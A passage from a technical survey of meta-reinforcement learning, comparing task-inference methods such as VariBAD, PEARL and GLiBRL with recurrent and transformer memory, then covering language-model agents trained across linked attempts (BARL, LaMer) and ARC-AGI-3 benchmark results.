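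The figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. VariBAD's 29% average for picking and placing comes from 20 runs, of which 6 learned the task and 14 learned nothing. The paper attributes the failures to too little exploration during training. If the training data looks the same for every task, the encoder can't learn to identify which task it is in.

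### PEARL: acting on a sampled task

PEARL also infers a vector $z$, but its policy acts on one sampled value instead of the whole belief:

1. The agent stores its transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
2. An encoder converts each transition separately into a normal distribution over $z$, and PEARL multiplies these distributions together to get the belief.
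3. The agent draws one $z$ from the belief and acts for a whole episode as if it described the true task.
4. After the episode, it adds the new transitions, updates the belief and draws again.

PEARL is a learned version of Thompson sampling with one draw per episode. If the two pulls of the three-lever problem form one episode, an ideal version of PEARL earns 0.9, compared with 1.4 for the Bayes-optimal policy. *VariBAD* shows the same weakness in PEARL on a task where the goal lies somewhere on a semicircle. PEARL heads for one guessed position per episode and often needs many episodes to find the goal, while VariBAD walks along the semicircle until it reaches it.

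Because multiplication ignores order, PEARL's encoder can use random samples of stored transitions. This suits off-policy algorithms, which learn from data collected by older versions of the policy, whereas on-policy algorithms such as PPO mostly need fresh data. PEARL therefore needed far fewer training steps than VariBAD on the simulated robots.

The multiplication has a flaw, however, which You and Kurniawati (2025), in *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models*, derive from Bayes' rule. With $N$ transitions $c_1, \dots, c_N$ that are independent given the task, the exact posterior satisfies

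$$p(z \mid c_1, \dots, c_N) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(z)^{\frac{1}{N}-1}\, p(z \mid c_i).$$

The correct factor for one transition depends on $N$, but the encoder processes each transition separately and doesn't receive $N$ as an input. Suppose the prior and the noise in each observation both have variance 1. The posterior's precision, which is one divided by its variance, should be $N+1$, so each factor should contribute 2 when there is one transition and 1.1 when there are ten. An encoder that always contributes 2 reaches a precision of 20 after ten transitions instead of 11, so the agent is overconfident. Multiplying by the prior once, as a separate factor, would solve this, because each transition would then always contribute 1.

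### How far a well-tuned memory gets

Papers that propose specialized methods usually compare them with a recurrent agent, which usually does worse. Ni and colleagues (2022) suspected that these recurrent agents were badly implemented. They began by sorting several research areas according to what is hidden and what the agent should maximize:

| Problem | What the hidden variable determines | Fixed within an episode? | Objective | Does testing go beyond the training range? |
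|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard POMDP | Dynamics and rewards | No | Average | No |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | Usually rewards | Yes | Average | No |
| Robust reinforcement learning | Usually dynamics | Usually | Worst case | No |
| Generalization | Usually dynamics | Usually | Average | Usually |
| Temporal credit assignment | Rewards | No | Average | No |

In temporal credit assignment, a reward depends on something the agent did much earlier. For example, an agent can open a door at the end of an episode only if it picked up a key at the start.

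A recurrent agent can in principle handle all five. Ni and colleagues built one with separate recurrent networks for choosing actions and for estimating their value, and trained it with the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC. They then compared it with six specialized methods on the benchmarks that the inventors of those methods had used:

| Type of problem | Specialized method | Environments | Recurrent agent at least as good |
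|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden positions or velocities | VRM | 8 | 7 |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | VariBAD, off-policy version | 3 | 3 |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | VariBAD, original version | 3 | 1 |
| Robust reinforcement learning | MRPO | 3 | 3 |
| Generalization | EPOpt | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal credit assignment | IMPALA+SR | 2 | 2 |

The recurrent agent matched or beat the specialized method in 18 of 21 environments. On the two credit-assignment tasks, it needed about a hundredth as much experience as IMPALA+SR, which is itself a recurrent off-policy method.

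Two of the three losses were to the original VariBAD, on Ant-Dir and Humanoid-Dir, where a four-legged or humanoid robot must discover which way to run. Ni and colleagues attribute them to the learning algorithm, because TD3 and SAC did worse than PPO, which VariBAD uses, even when the agent was told the direction. If that is the cause, these losses are weak evidence about whether explicit inference is better than general memory. The third loss was to VRM, on a walking robot that observed velocities but not positions, and changing one setting put the recurrent agent ahead.

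These settings had large effects. The table shows the environments where changing one setting made the biggest difference. Scores are returns, except in the Hopper row.

| Change | Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add past rewards to the inputs | Walker, velocities hidden | 982 | 1,345 |
| Replace TD3 with SAC | Ant, velocities hidden | 311 | 2,124 |
| Replace the LSTM with a GRU, a simpler recurrent network | Walker with unknown physics, worst tasks | 766 | 931 |
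| Train on sequences of 400 steps instead of 64 | Cheetah with a hidden target speed | −85.2 | −74.6 |
| Train on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 | Hopper with physics outside the training range | 29% success | 42% success |
| Train on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 | Walker, positions hidden | 121 | 264 |

Past rewards help the walking robot infer its hidden velocity because it earns them partly for moving forward. The best sequence length depends on the problem. An agent can estimate a velocity from two successive positions, but it may need hundreds of steps to settle on a target speed.

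Sharing one recurrent network between action selection and value estimation was the most damaging design choice. The agent failed to learn in both simple problems where Ni and colleagues tried it. Gradients from the two parts differed greatly in size, so value estimation probably dominated what the shared network learned. Several earlier papers had used this design for their recurrent baseline.

The 18 wins should be discounted somewhat. Ni and colleagues tried many combinations of settings and reported the one that scored best across each benchmark, while the specialized methods mostly ran with their published settings. Each result comes from only four training runs. The recurrent agent also often beat its oracle policy, which should be at least as good. Ni and colleagues explain that they didn't tune the oracles separately, so the oracle scores aren't reliable upper limits. The experiment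 shows that general recurrent agents can compete with specialized methods, but not that they are better.

### When adaptation can replace pessimism

The robust benchmark bears most directly on the relation between the two reductions. Its three simulated robots have unknown density and friction, which stay fixed during an episode. MRPO trains for the worst case, whereas the recurrent agent trains for the average. Ni and colleagues tested both on 100 settings per robot and averaged the returns in the worst 10, which is the CVaR over tasks at $\alpha = 0.1$. The recurrent agent did at least as well as MRPO on all three robots and much better on the Cheetah, a running robot.

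In the three-lever problem, an agent trained on the average can also do well in the worst case. With ten pulls and a uniform prior, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls A first and switches if A gives no reward. It gets a return of 10 in environment 1 and 7.2 in environment 2. Without memory, the best worst-case policy pulls S every time and gets 6. Adding memory raises the worst-case return by 1.2, even though the agent is trained only on the average. Training an agent with memory for the worst case would add another 0.8.

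It is less clear whether this explains the result against MRPO. Ni and colleagues list MRPO as having access to the hidden physical parameters. If its policy uses them, it has nothing to infer, and the recurrent agent must have done better for another reason, such as a more efficient learning algorithm. The recurrent agent also outperformed its oracle on the Cheetah, which also suggests that something other than adaptation helped. Its best version for this benchmark received only observations, without past actions or rewards. These results are compatible with adaptation but don't show how much it contributed.

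The test settings also came from the same ranges as the training settings. In the generalization benchmark, when settings fell outside the training ranges, the recurrent agent's success rate dropped from 76% to 30% on the hopping robot and from 99% to 66% on the running one. It still did better there than EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes, so pessimism about the training range did not prevent the problem either. Memory can replace pessimism about environments the agent has practised in, but the agent has no reason to learn how to respond to others.

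MRPO's one clear practical advantage is speed. It took 0.4 hours to run a million simulation steps, while the recurrent agent took 7 hours. Ni and colleagues consider the amount of experience an agent needs more important than computing time, which is reasonable when the data come from a real robot but less so when they come from a fast simulator.

### Memory on real robots

Some early evidence that memory helps outside simulation comes from robotics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm to push a puck in a simulator that randomly changed masses, friction and other properties each episode. On the real arm, a policy with an LSTM succeeded more often than a memoryless policy trained the same way.

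In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a policy with an LSTM and widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. When the researchers erased the LSTM's memory partway through a simulated trial, the hand took longer to turn the cube and then sped up again. This is more direct evidence of adaptation than a high success rate, because the weights stayed the same and only the memory changed.

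In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues used explicit inference. They first trained a walking policy that received a compressed description of the simulator's true physical settings, then trained a second network to estimate this description from the robot's recent states and actions. The resulting policy did better than both one that couldn't adapt and one that tried to estimate the physical settings themselves. A walking policy doesn't need separate estimates of mass and friction if different combinations call for the same movements.

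### Transformers as general memory

A recurrent network has to compress its whole history into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer keeps a window of past steps and uses attention to find those relevant to the current decision. Researchers often call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from the contents of its window while its weights stay fixed. RL² also adapts with fixed weights, but its memory is the hidden state of a recurrent network.

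Hoppmann and Scholz trace the development from RL² to the Adaptive Agent, a large DeepMind agent that relies on general memory. DeepMind trained it on automatically chosen tasks and used distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Hoppmann and Scholz note that large general models increasingly show behaviours that researchers once needed special training schemes to produce. This favours general memory when designers can train on a very wide range of tasks.

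The results on robot manipulation are more mixed. You and Kurniawati compared several kinds of agent on ML10 and ML45, the harder Meta-World tests. ML10 has 10 kinds of training task, such as opening a window, and ML45 has 45. Each tests agents on five other kinds of task. The table gives each method's average rank on the test tasks during training, where 1 would mean the method was best on every task.

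| Method | How it adapts | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Gradient steps | 2.25 | 2.48 |
| GLiBRL | Explicit task inference | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| ECET | Transformer | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| RL² | Recurrent memory | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| TrMRL | Transformer | 3.32 | 3.72 |
| AMAGO | Transformer | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| VariBAD | Explicit task inference | 3.94 | 3.83 |

No kind of agent is consistently ahead. The two methods with explicit inference are near opposite ends of the table, and RL² ranks above two of the three transformers and above VariBAD, which clearly beat it on ML1. The transformer results come from another paper, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. GLiBRL, proposed by You and Kurniawati, had the highest overall success rate on both tests, but it ranked slightly below MAML on ML10 because it did poorly on some tasks. For example, its average rank on sweeping an object into a hole was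 4.43, compared with 1.38 for ECET.

### Exact inference with a learned model

GLiBRL replaces VariBAD's approximate belief with an exact one. Neural networks learn features of each transition that are useful across all tasks. Within a task, rewards and next states are weighted sums of these features plus noise, and only the weights and the noise level differ between tasks. Inferring the task is then Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution. For the reward weights $w$, the posterior mean is

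$$\bar{w}' = \left(C^{\top} C + \Xi\right)^{-1}\left(C^{\top} r + \Xi\, \bar{w}\right),$$

where each row of $C$ contains the features of one transition, $r$ lists the rewards, $\bar{w}$ is the prior mean and $\Xi$ describes how strongly the prior holds the weights there.

A simplified version for the three-lever problem needs only one unknown weight $w$, which is 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. The rewards are $w$ for A, $0.8 - 0.8w$ for B and 0.6 for S. With a prior mean of 0.5 and $\Xi = 0.1$, if pulling A gives zero reward, the estimate of $w$ falls from 0.5 to $0.05/1.1 \approx 0.045$, and the predicted reward from B rises from 0.4 to about 0.76. Pulling S leaves the estimate unchanged. The two sums in the formula add contributions from separate transitions, so the order of the transitions doesn't affect the estimate, which is correct for a fixed task.

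On simulated running robots, GLiBRL matched or beat RL², VariBAD and the transformer TrMRL with a tenth of their training steps. But GLiBRL used SAC, while the other three used PPO, which generally needs more data. The GLiBRL paper (You and Kurniawati) argues that these methods can't easily switch to an off-policy algorithm because the order of the data affects their memory. Ni and colleagues had already trained recurrent agents successfully with both TD3 and SAC, so a comparison with a tuned agent of that kind would have been more informative. The comparison with PEARL is fairer because both methods used SAC for a million steps. GLiBRL's return was up to 1.8 times as high as PEARL's.

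GLiBRL also leaves out the uncertainty around its posterior means when it passes them to the policy, because including it made training unstable. A Bayes-optimal agent generally needs both the means and the uncertainty. For example, an agent with an estimate of $w = 0.5$ should try A if it is uncertain between the two environments, but should pull S if it is certain that $w$ is 0.5.

### What the encoder should see and predict

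*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enayati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) combines a transformer with explicit task inference. Its method, CRAFT, works much like VariBAD, but the encoder takes only states and rewards as input. It omits actions so that the belief describes the task instead of the current policy, and the encoder could also learn from recordings without actions.

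This works if states and rewards reveal enough about what the agent did, as they usually do when a robot arm moves an object. They reveal too little in the three-lever problem, where a reward of 0 indicates environment 2 if the agent pulled A but environment 1 if it pulled B. The encoder could interpret the reward only by learning which lever the current policy tends to pull, which would make the belief depend on the policy after all.

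Their experiments on ML10 give actual success rates:

| Method | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 69% | 19% |
| CRAFT, also predicting next states | 58% | 18% |
| SDVT | 66% | 24% |
| VariBAD | 45% | 10% |

CRAFT did best on the training tasks and SDVT on the test tasks. SDVT extends VariBAD by describing tasks as mixtures of subtasks. It also trains the policy on imagined mixtures that don't occur among the training tasks, which in Bayesian terms widens the prior. All these methods still failed on at least three quarters of attempts at new kinds of task. None succeeded more than about 1% of the time at placing an object on a shelf.

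The second row suggests that predicting more isn't always better. Soufi Enayati and colleagues think that predicting next states constrained the belief unnecessarily. *VariBAD* reports a similar result for a walking robot, which performed better when the model predicted only rewards, even though the robot's physics was what varied. As with the legged robot that didn't need its exact mass, a belief has to distinguish tasks only where the difference affects what the agent should do.

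When almost all rewards are zero, a decoder trained to predict them can be right nearly all the time without using any information about the task. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Qian, 2025) addresses this problem with SimBelief, which trains an encoder to place two tasks close together if they have similar rewards, similar transitions and similar relations between movements and the actions that cause them. The policy combines the encoder's task belief with a second belief learned, as in VariBAD, by reconstructing the agent's experience.

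Zhang and Qian tested SimBelief on six problems with sparse rewards, including reaching, pushing and lifting with a robot arm. It adapted better than PEARL, VariBAD and RL², with three training runs per method. It also performed better than these methods when hidden goals lay outside the training range. In the five randomly chosen examples shown with goals on a larger semicircle than in training, it found the target within two episodes. These new goals are still much more like the training goals than ML10's test tasks are like its training tasks.

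### Choosing a design

The evidence supports starting with a general memory. The agent should have separate recurrent networks for actions and values, and its inputs should include past actions and rewards unless tests show they don't help. Before attributing a poor result to the memory, the designer should give the agent the hidden variable and check that the same learning algorithm can then solve the problem. On Ant-Dir and Humanoid-Dir, this check suggested that the learning algorithm was the cause of the poor results.

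Adding a prediction task is worthwhile when reward alone is too weak a signal to train the memory. Two results support this. In the 11-lever bandit test, only the predictive agent learned to use the informative lever consistently, and VariBAD's belief stayed stable in trials longer than those in training. If the simulator can provide the true task, predicting it is simpler than reconstructing everything the agent observes. In either case, the policy should receive the belief, including its uncertainty, instead of one sampled task. Sampling made PEARL slow to search the semicircle.

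If test tasks may differ in kind from the training tasks, the choice of training tasks probably matters more than the choice of memory. SDVT's imagined tasks raised VariBAD's success rate on the ML10 test tasks from 10% to 24%, while CRAFT's stronger encoder raised it to 19%.

Building in the assumption of a fixed task is risky unless the designer is sure the task won't change. Suppose an agent in the three-lever problem estimates $w$ by averaging its evidence and always pulls the lever with the highest predicted reward. It pulls A five times in environment 1 and gets 1 each time. Then the environment switches. After four pulls with no reward, its estimate of $w$ is 5/9, so it predicts 0.56 from A, 0.36 from B and 0.6 from S. It changes to S, which gives no evidence about $w$, so it never pulls B, which now gives 0.8. A recurrent agent trained on such switches could learn to change to B after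 the first zero.

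## Language-model agents that work out the task during use

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its memory is the context window, the text it can read while it writes. When the model works as an agent, the window also holds its past actions and the environment's responses. Like RL², the model normally keeps its weights fixed during use, so any improvement on an unfamiliar task has to come from the text in the window.

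*Align While Search* (2025) models such agents as acting in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. One of its test environments is ALFWorld, a simulated house that the agent knows only through written descriptions. If the task is to find a mug, the mug's location is hidden. The agent starts with some idea of where people keep mugs and updates it after opening each drawer.

### What single attempts leave out

In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts each training problem several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The attempts are independent, so the model cannot use what it found out in one attempt during another. A failed attempt gets no credit for revealing something useful.

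In the three-lever problem with one pull per attempt, this training produces an agent that always pulls S, even if it later gets two attempts in the same environment and can read the first. To learn to start with A, it has to train on linked attempts. If the second attempt's reward has weight $\gamma$, pulling A first is worth $0.5 + 0.9\gamma$ and pulling S first is worth $0.6 + 0.6\gamma$, so pulling A first is better when $\gamma$ is above 1/3.

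A model can also explore within one attempt by trying an approach, seeing that it doesn't work and going back. Single-attempt training can reward this only if the model doesn't already know the answer.

### BARL: treating the answer as hidden

In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study models that write out their reasoning before they answer a mathematics problem. Each stretch of reasoning counts as an action. If the correct answer to a training problem never changes, the best policy is to state it at once, because every wrong step uses up tokens. To test this, they limited a model's responses to 32 tokens and trained it repeatedly on the same problems. It learned to skip the reasoning, and its training accuracy matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems.

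BARL (Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning) treats the correct answer as the hidden environment. Each candidate answer defines an MDP in which that answer is correct, and the model maximizes its expected return under the posterior over these MDPs.

They support this with a theorem about a binary tree of depth $d$, where one of the $2^d$ leaves gives a reward of 1. The agent walks down from the root, and from a leaf it can jump back and try again. An adaptive agent rules out each leaf it has visited, so it always finds the reward and gets a return of 1. According to the proof, an agent that sees only its current position has an expected return of at most $1/2^d$, or about 0.001 for a depth of 10.

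That figure is right for a deterministic memoryless policy, which always walks to the same leaf. For randomized policies, the proof counts only one walk, although these policies can also jump back to the root. With a depth of 10, the adaptive agent may need 1,024 walks to try every leaf. In the same number of walks, an agent that tosses a coin at every fork finds the reward with a probability of about 63%. The adaptive policy's advantage is therefore exponential over deterministic memoryless policies but less than a factor of two over this random one.

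A small synthetic task shows the same contrast in training. The agent writes a sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2 that must include the digit in its prompt three times in a row. It has 29 steps, just enough for a sequence that contains all 27 possible triplets. The prompt is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Ordinary training quickly produced an agent that wrote 000 and 111 and failed on the new prompt. BARL instead rewarded the agent for each new candidate triplet it tried, and this agent did well in the test. It did even better when the candidates were only 000, 111 and 222.

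This comparison favours BARL because its candidates include 222, the answer to the test. The ordinary agent never received a reward for that triplet. Some of BARL's advantage therefore comes from a prior, supplied by the designer, that covers the test environment.

For mathematics problems, the candidates come from the model itself:

1. The model writes several solutions to a training problem (five in the experiments), and BARL collects their answers. It adds the true answer to the list.
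2. BARL divides each solution into steps of 128 tokens. The reward for a step is the increase in the probability that the model would give the true answer if it stopped there.
3. For each candidate, BARL also computes what the rewards would have been if that candidate were correct.
4. It weights the candidates, averages each step's value over them, and trains the model to prefer steps with a high average.

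The weight of candidate answer $y_i$ after the text $s_t$ is

$$w_i \;\propto\; \pi(y_i \mid s_t) \prod_{k<t} e^{-\beta\, |r_k - r_k^{(i)}|},$$

where $\pi(y_i \mid s_t)$ is the model's probability of giving that answer, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $r_k^{(i)}$ is the reward if $y_i$ were correct, and $\beta$ is 1 in the mathematics experiments. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.2. If an earlier step raised the wrong answer's probability by 0.5 and left the true answer's unchanged, the two rewards differ by 0.5. BARL then multiplies the wrong answer's weight by about 0.61, and its share of the total falls from 75% to 65%. The true answer always predicts the rewards exactly, so it never loses weight in this way.

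Zhang and colleagues compared BARL with GRPO, a standard algorithm that rewards only the final result, and with a method that adds the step rewards but has no candidate answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Step rewards only | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.6 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.4 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
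| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

Adding the candidates raised scores by only 0.6 or 0.7 points over step rewards alone, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points across three training runs. But in tests with the smallest model, BARL used up to 39% fewer tokens than step rewards alone and up to 50% fewer than GRPO.

The number of times a model reconsidered its approach was a poor measure of exploration. Before training with BARL, the smallest model more often wrote that it was reconsidering, but it solved fewer problems than it did afterward. Zhang and colleagues also tried to represent uncertainty with an ensemble of value functions, as APE-V does, but the ensemble members shared most of their parameters and didn't disagree in a useful way.

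### If the model can read everything, what is hidden?

One can object that a language model's state is the text so far, which the model sees in full, so the problem is an ordinary MDP.

The agent's text can be treated as a state, since any POMDP becomes an MDP if we replace its states with complete histories. This is the Bayes-adaptive MDP again, with the history in place of the belief. But the history doesn't contain the location of the mug, so the probability that the next line of text reports a mug in the drawer is an average over the places where the mug could be. The agent still has to decide whether looking is worth the time, and treating the text as a state doesn't make that decision easier.

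Zhang and colleagues reply that the text leaves out the rewards, so it isn't the full history. This is true in training, where the step rewards depend on the true answer. But no rewards are available at test time, and their own derivation then treats the policy as a function of the text alone. A model trained with BARL and one trained with GRPO have the same information when given a new problem, but their training rewarded different behaviors.

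In mathematics, the problem statement determines the answer, which is hidden only because the model can't work it out immediately, much as the right move in a new level is uncertain in the epistemic POMDP. *ECHO* (2026) separates this case from tasks where the unknown lies outside the model and only the environment's replies can reveal it. It proves that adaptation can matter in these tasks with an example in which each observation identifies the correct next action. A policy that reads the history always succeeds, while one that knows only the turn number can't use the observations.

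The objection does show that "Markovian" is misleading for ordinary training of language models, because a transformer that reads its whole context can adapt within an attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning on varied tasks already maximizes the average return of such a policy, but it fails to produce exploration when the model can memorize the training answers or when exploring helps only in a later attempt.

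### LaMer: reward across linked attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, train for that later benefit. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to $N = 3$ episodes in the same task, each from the same starting point, and stops when one succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a new plan. The next episode's context contains the earlier actions and observations together with the reflections. The objective is

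$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{k=1}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,k-1}\, G_k \right],$$

where $G_k$ is the discounted return of episode $k$ and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much later episodes count. At 0, only the first attempt matters. The default is 0.6, which in the three-lever problem would make pulling A first worth 1.04 and S first 0.96. Training also rewards each reflection according to the return of the episode that follows it.

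The main comparison used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in three environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a 6×6 board that it can see in full. MineSweeper hides three mines on a board of the same size. Webshop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. GiGPO is the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method tested, and LaMer uses the same algorithm for its updates.

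| Environment | Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The GiGPO agent gains little from extra attempts at Sokoban. It solves 44.1% of the puzzles within three attempts, but would solve 80% if every attempt had an independent 41.6% chance of success. The gap is partly because some puzzles are harder than others, but the agent also tends to repeat itself. Jiang and colleagues measured how varied the agents' attempts were and found that ordinary training had reduced the variety more than LaMer had.

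In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse than GiGPO on the first attempt, so GiGPO is the better choice when only one attempt is allowed. An agent that gives up immediate reward for information would be expected to do worse at first, but this doesn't always happen. With a different model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, LaMer was also ahead on the first MineSweeper attempt, by 47.7% to 39.1%.

The GiGPO agent in the table couldn't read its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same memory as LaMer, its success rate within three attempts changed to 47.9% in Sokoban, 60.4% in MineSweeper and 74.0% in Webshop. LaMer leads this fairer baseline by 8, 14 and 15 points, so the agent needs to train with the memory as well as have it.

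For each task, LaMer trained on eight series of three episodes and GiGPO on 24 separate episodes, so both used the same number of episodes per update. But LaMer has to run the episodes in a series one after another, and its training took about twice as long. Jiang and colleagues don't report how GiGPO performs with twice the training time.

What the agent carries from one attempt to the next made a large difference:

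| Contents of memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions and observations | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Using only reflections worked best in every environment. Like a belief, they keep what matters for the next attempt and drop the rest. Without them, LaMer solved fewer Sokoban puzzles than ordinary training did, so linking attempts doesn't help by itself.

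The agent sees the whole Sokoban board, so the result there can't come from uncovering hidden facts about it. The only uncertainty is about where a plan will lead, which the model can't calculate but a failed attempt reveals. In MineSweeper, by contrast, the positions of the mines are hidden.

LaMer also did better than ordinary training on tasks outside its training set. In ALFWorld, the agents trained on four kinds of household task and were tested on two others. On cooling an object and putting it away, the success rate was 81.0% with LaMer and 58.1% with ordinary training. On placing two objects, it was 50.2% with LaMer and 36.0% with ordinary training. The test tasks used the same house and set of actions as the training tasks, so they differed only modestly from what the agents had practised.

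### Variations on linked attempts

Several works from 2026 change how success is measured or what adapts. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to settings with other agents, where the hidden variable includes how an opponent plays. Training uses only the reward from the final episode, so the agent can practice in earlier episodes without being penalized for poor results.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) leaves out external memory and elaborate instructions for reflection to isolate the effect of training over several episodes. It uses only five training environments, and its tasks are short because the history grows with every attempt and must fit within a context limit of 32,000 tokens.

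*Meta-TTL* (2026) learns instructions instead of training the model's weights. An inner loop rewrites the agent's prompt after each episode. An outer loop proposes changes to the instructions for this rewriting and keeps a change only if it improves results on validation tasks. This two-loop structure still makes it a form of meta-learning, so a designer can look for an adaptive policy without reinforcement learning on the weights.

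### Discovering the rules of a game: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. The agent receives a 64×64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people need when they first play it. An agent that explores wastefully therefore loses points even if it finishes.

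When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified score of a frontier model was 0.51%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July and that Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%. In September, the benchmark's organizer, ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

Other setups can give much higher scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, but only with a special setup. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the setup. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that much of the difference between setups comes from memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests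 and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At low effort, the same model gains 80 points when it keeps its reasoning. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed old context (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). In the official test, that model lost its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent in that position has to work out the game again from whatever it wrote down, like an RL² agent that loses its memory in the middle of a trial.

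With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Language models can therefore explore an unfamiliar environment efficiently. ARC Prize notes that these games are deterministic and have fixed goals. In a deterministic game, a single observation can permanently rule out a hypothesis, as one pull of A does in the three-lever problem, so high scores are less informative about how well a model weighs noisy evidence.

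The scores also don't show how the models acquired the ability. Their developers may have trained them on linked attempts, as in LaMer, or on single attempts at a great many games, and either could produce the same score. Marcus (2026) complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that little is known about how that system works.

Agents built from known parts can score highly without a special exploration policy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition, using an open model without internet access. It tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs, which serve as an explicit belief. It has no learned exploration policy and trains no weights on the test games, although one of the selected submissions used weights from earlier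 reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed so far, and plan with it. This method reached 99% on the public games with two Claude models and no weight changes, counting the better result wherever a weak first score led to a second run.

### Measuring adaptation separately from skill

A single score combines what a model already knew with what it learned during the test. Comparing two memory setups with the same weights, as ARC Prize does, gives a better idea of how much the score depends on carrying information forward. Reporting success after each attempt also helps. In MineSweeper, for example, LaMer does worse than ordinary training after one attempt but much better after three.

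Testing whether an agent draws the right conclusions requires tasks with a known posterior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives a language model a prior and the results of experiments, then either asks for its probabilities or reads them from its output. It compares these probabilities with the exact answer from Bayes' rule. Because the test uses the model's stated or predicted probabilities, it avoids a problem with probes, which can find a belief even in an untrained network.

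The same work measures an experiment's usefulness by its expected information gain, the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. This measure is appropriate for discovery, but it can misjudge an agent that acts for reward. With a uniform prior, pulling A or B in the three-lever problem gains one bit and pulling S gains none, but S is the better choice if it gives a reward of 0.95.
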